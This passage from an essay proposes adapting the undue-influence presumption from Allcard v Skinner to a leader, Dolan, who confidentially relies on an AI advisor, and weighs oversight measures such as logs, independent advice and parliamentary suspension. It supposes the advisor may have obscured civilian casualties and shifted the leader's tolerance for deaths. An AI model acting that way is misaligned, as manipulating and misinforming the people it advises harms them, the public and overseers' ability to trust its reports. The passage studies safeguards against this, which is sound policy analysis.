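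A similar rule for leaders would apply when a leader relies daily and confidentially on one advisor and there is a result that calls for explanation, such as a fivefold rise in the civilian deaths a president will accept. The burden of proof would then fall on the company and the officials who run the advisor. They would have to produce complete logs and show that it didn't obscure the casualties and that Dolan had regularly heard from people independent of it. If they couldn't, parliament could suspend the advisor without declaring Dolan's values wrong. Nobody would have to prove what she would have wanted without the advisor, which is the hardest thing to establish in the investigation.

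The presumption works best when the influencer gains something. A solicitor who inherits a client's house is expected to explain why, but an AI company may gain nothing from air strikes, and a change that benefits nobody in particular is less obviously suspicious. A court also can't undo a strike. People would disagree about which changes call for explanation, and would probably pick the ones they opposed. A general who is formally independent might still prepare his advice with the same AI system.

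People usually claim undue influence after they have escaped it, or their heirs do after they die, but Dolan doesn't think anyone has wronged her. Somebody else, such as a parliamentary committee, would need the right to start the inquiry and would need to use it quickly. The woman in *Allcard v Skinner* left the sisterhood in 1879 and waited about six years before suing for what remained of her money. The presumption was in her favour, but she lost because a majority of the judges held that she had waited too long.
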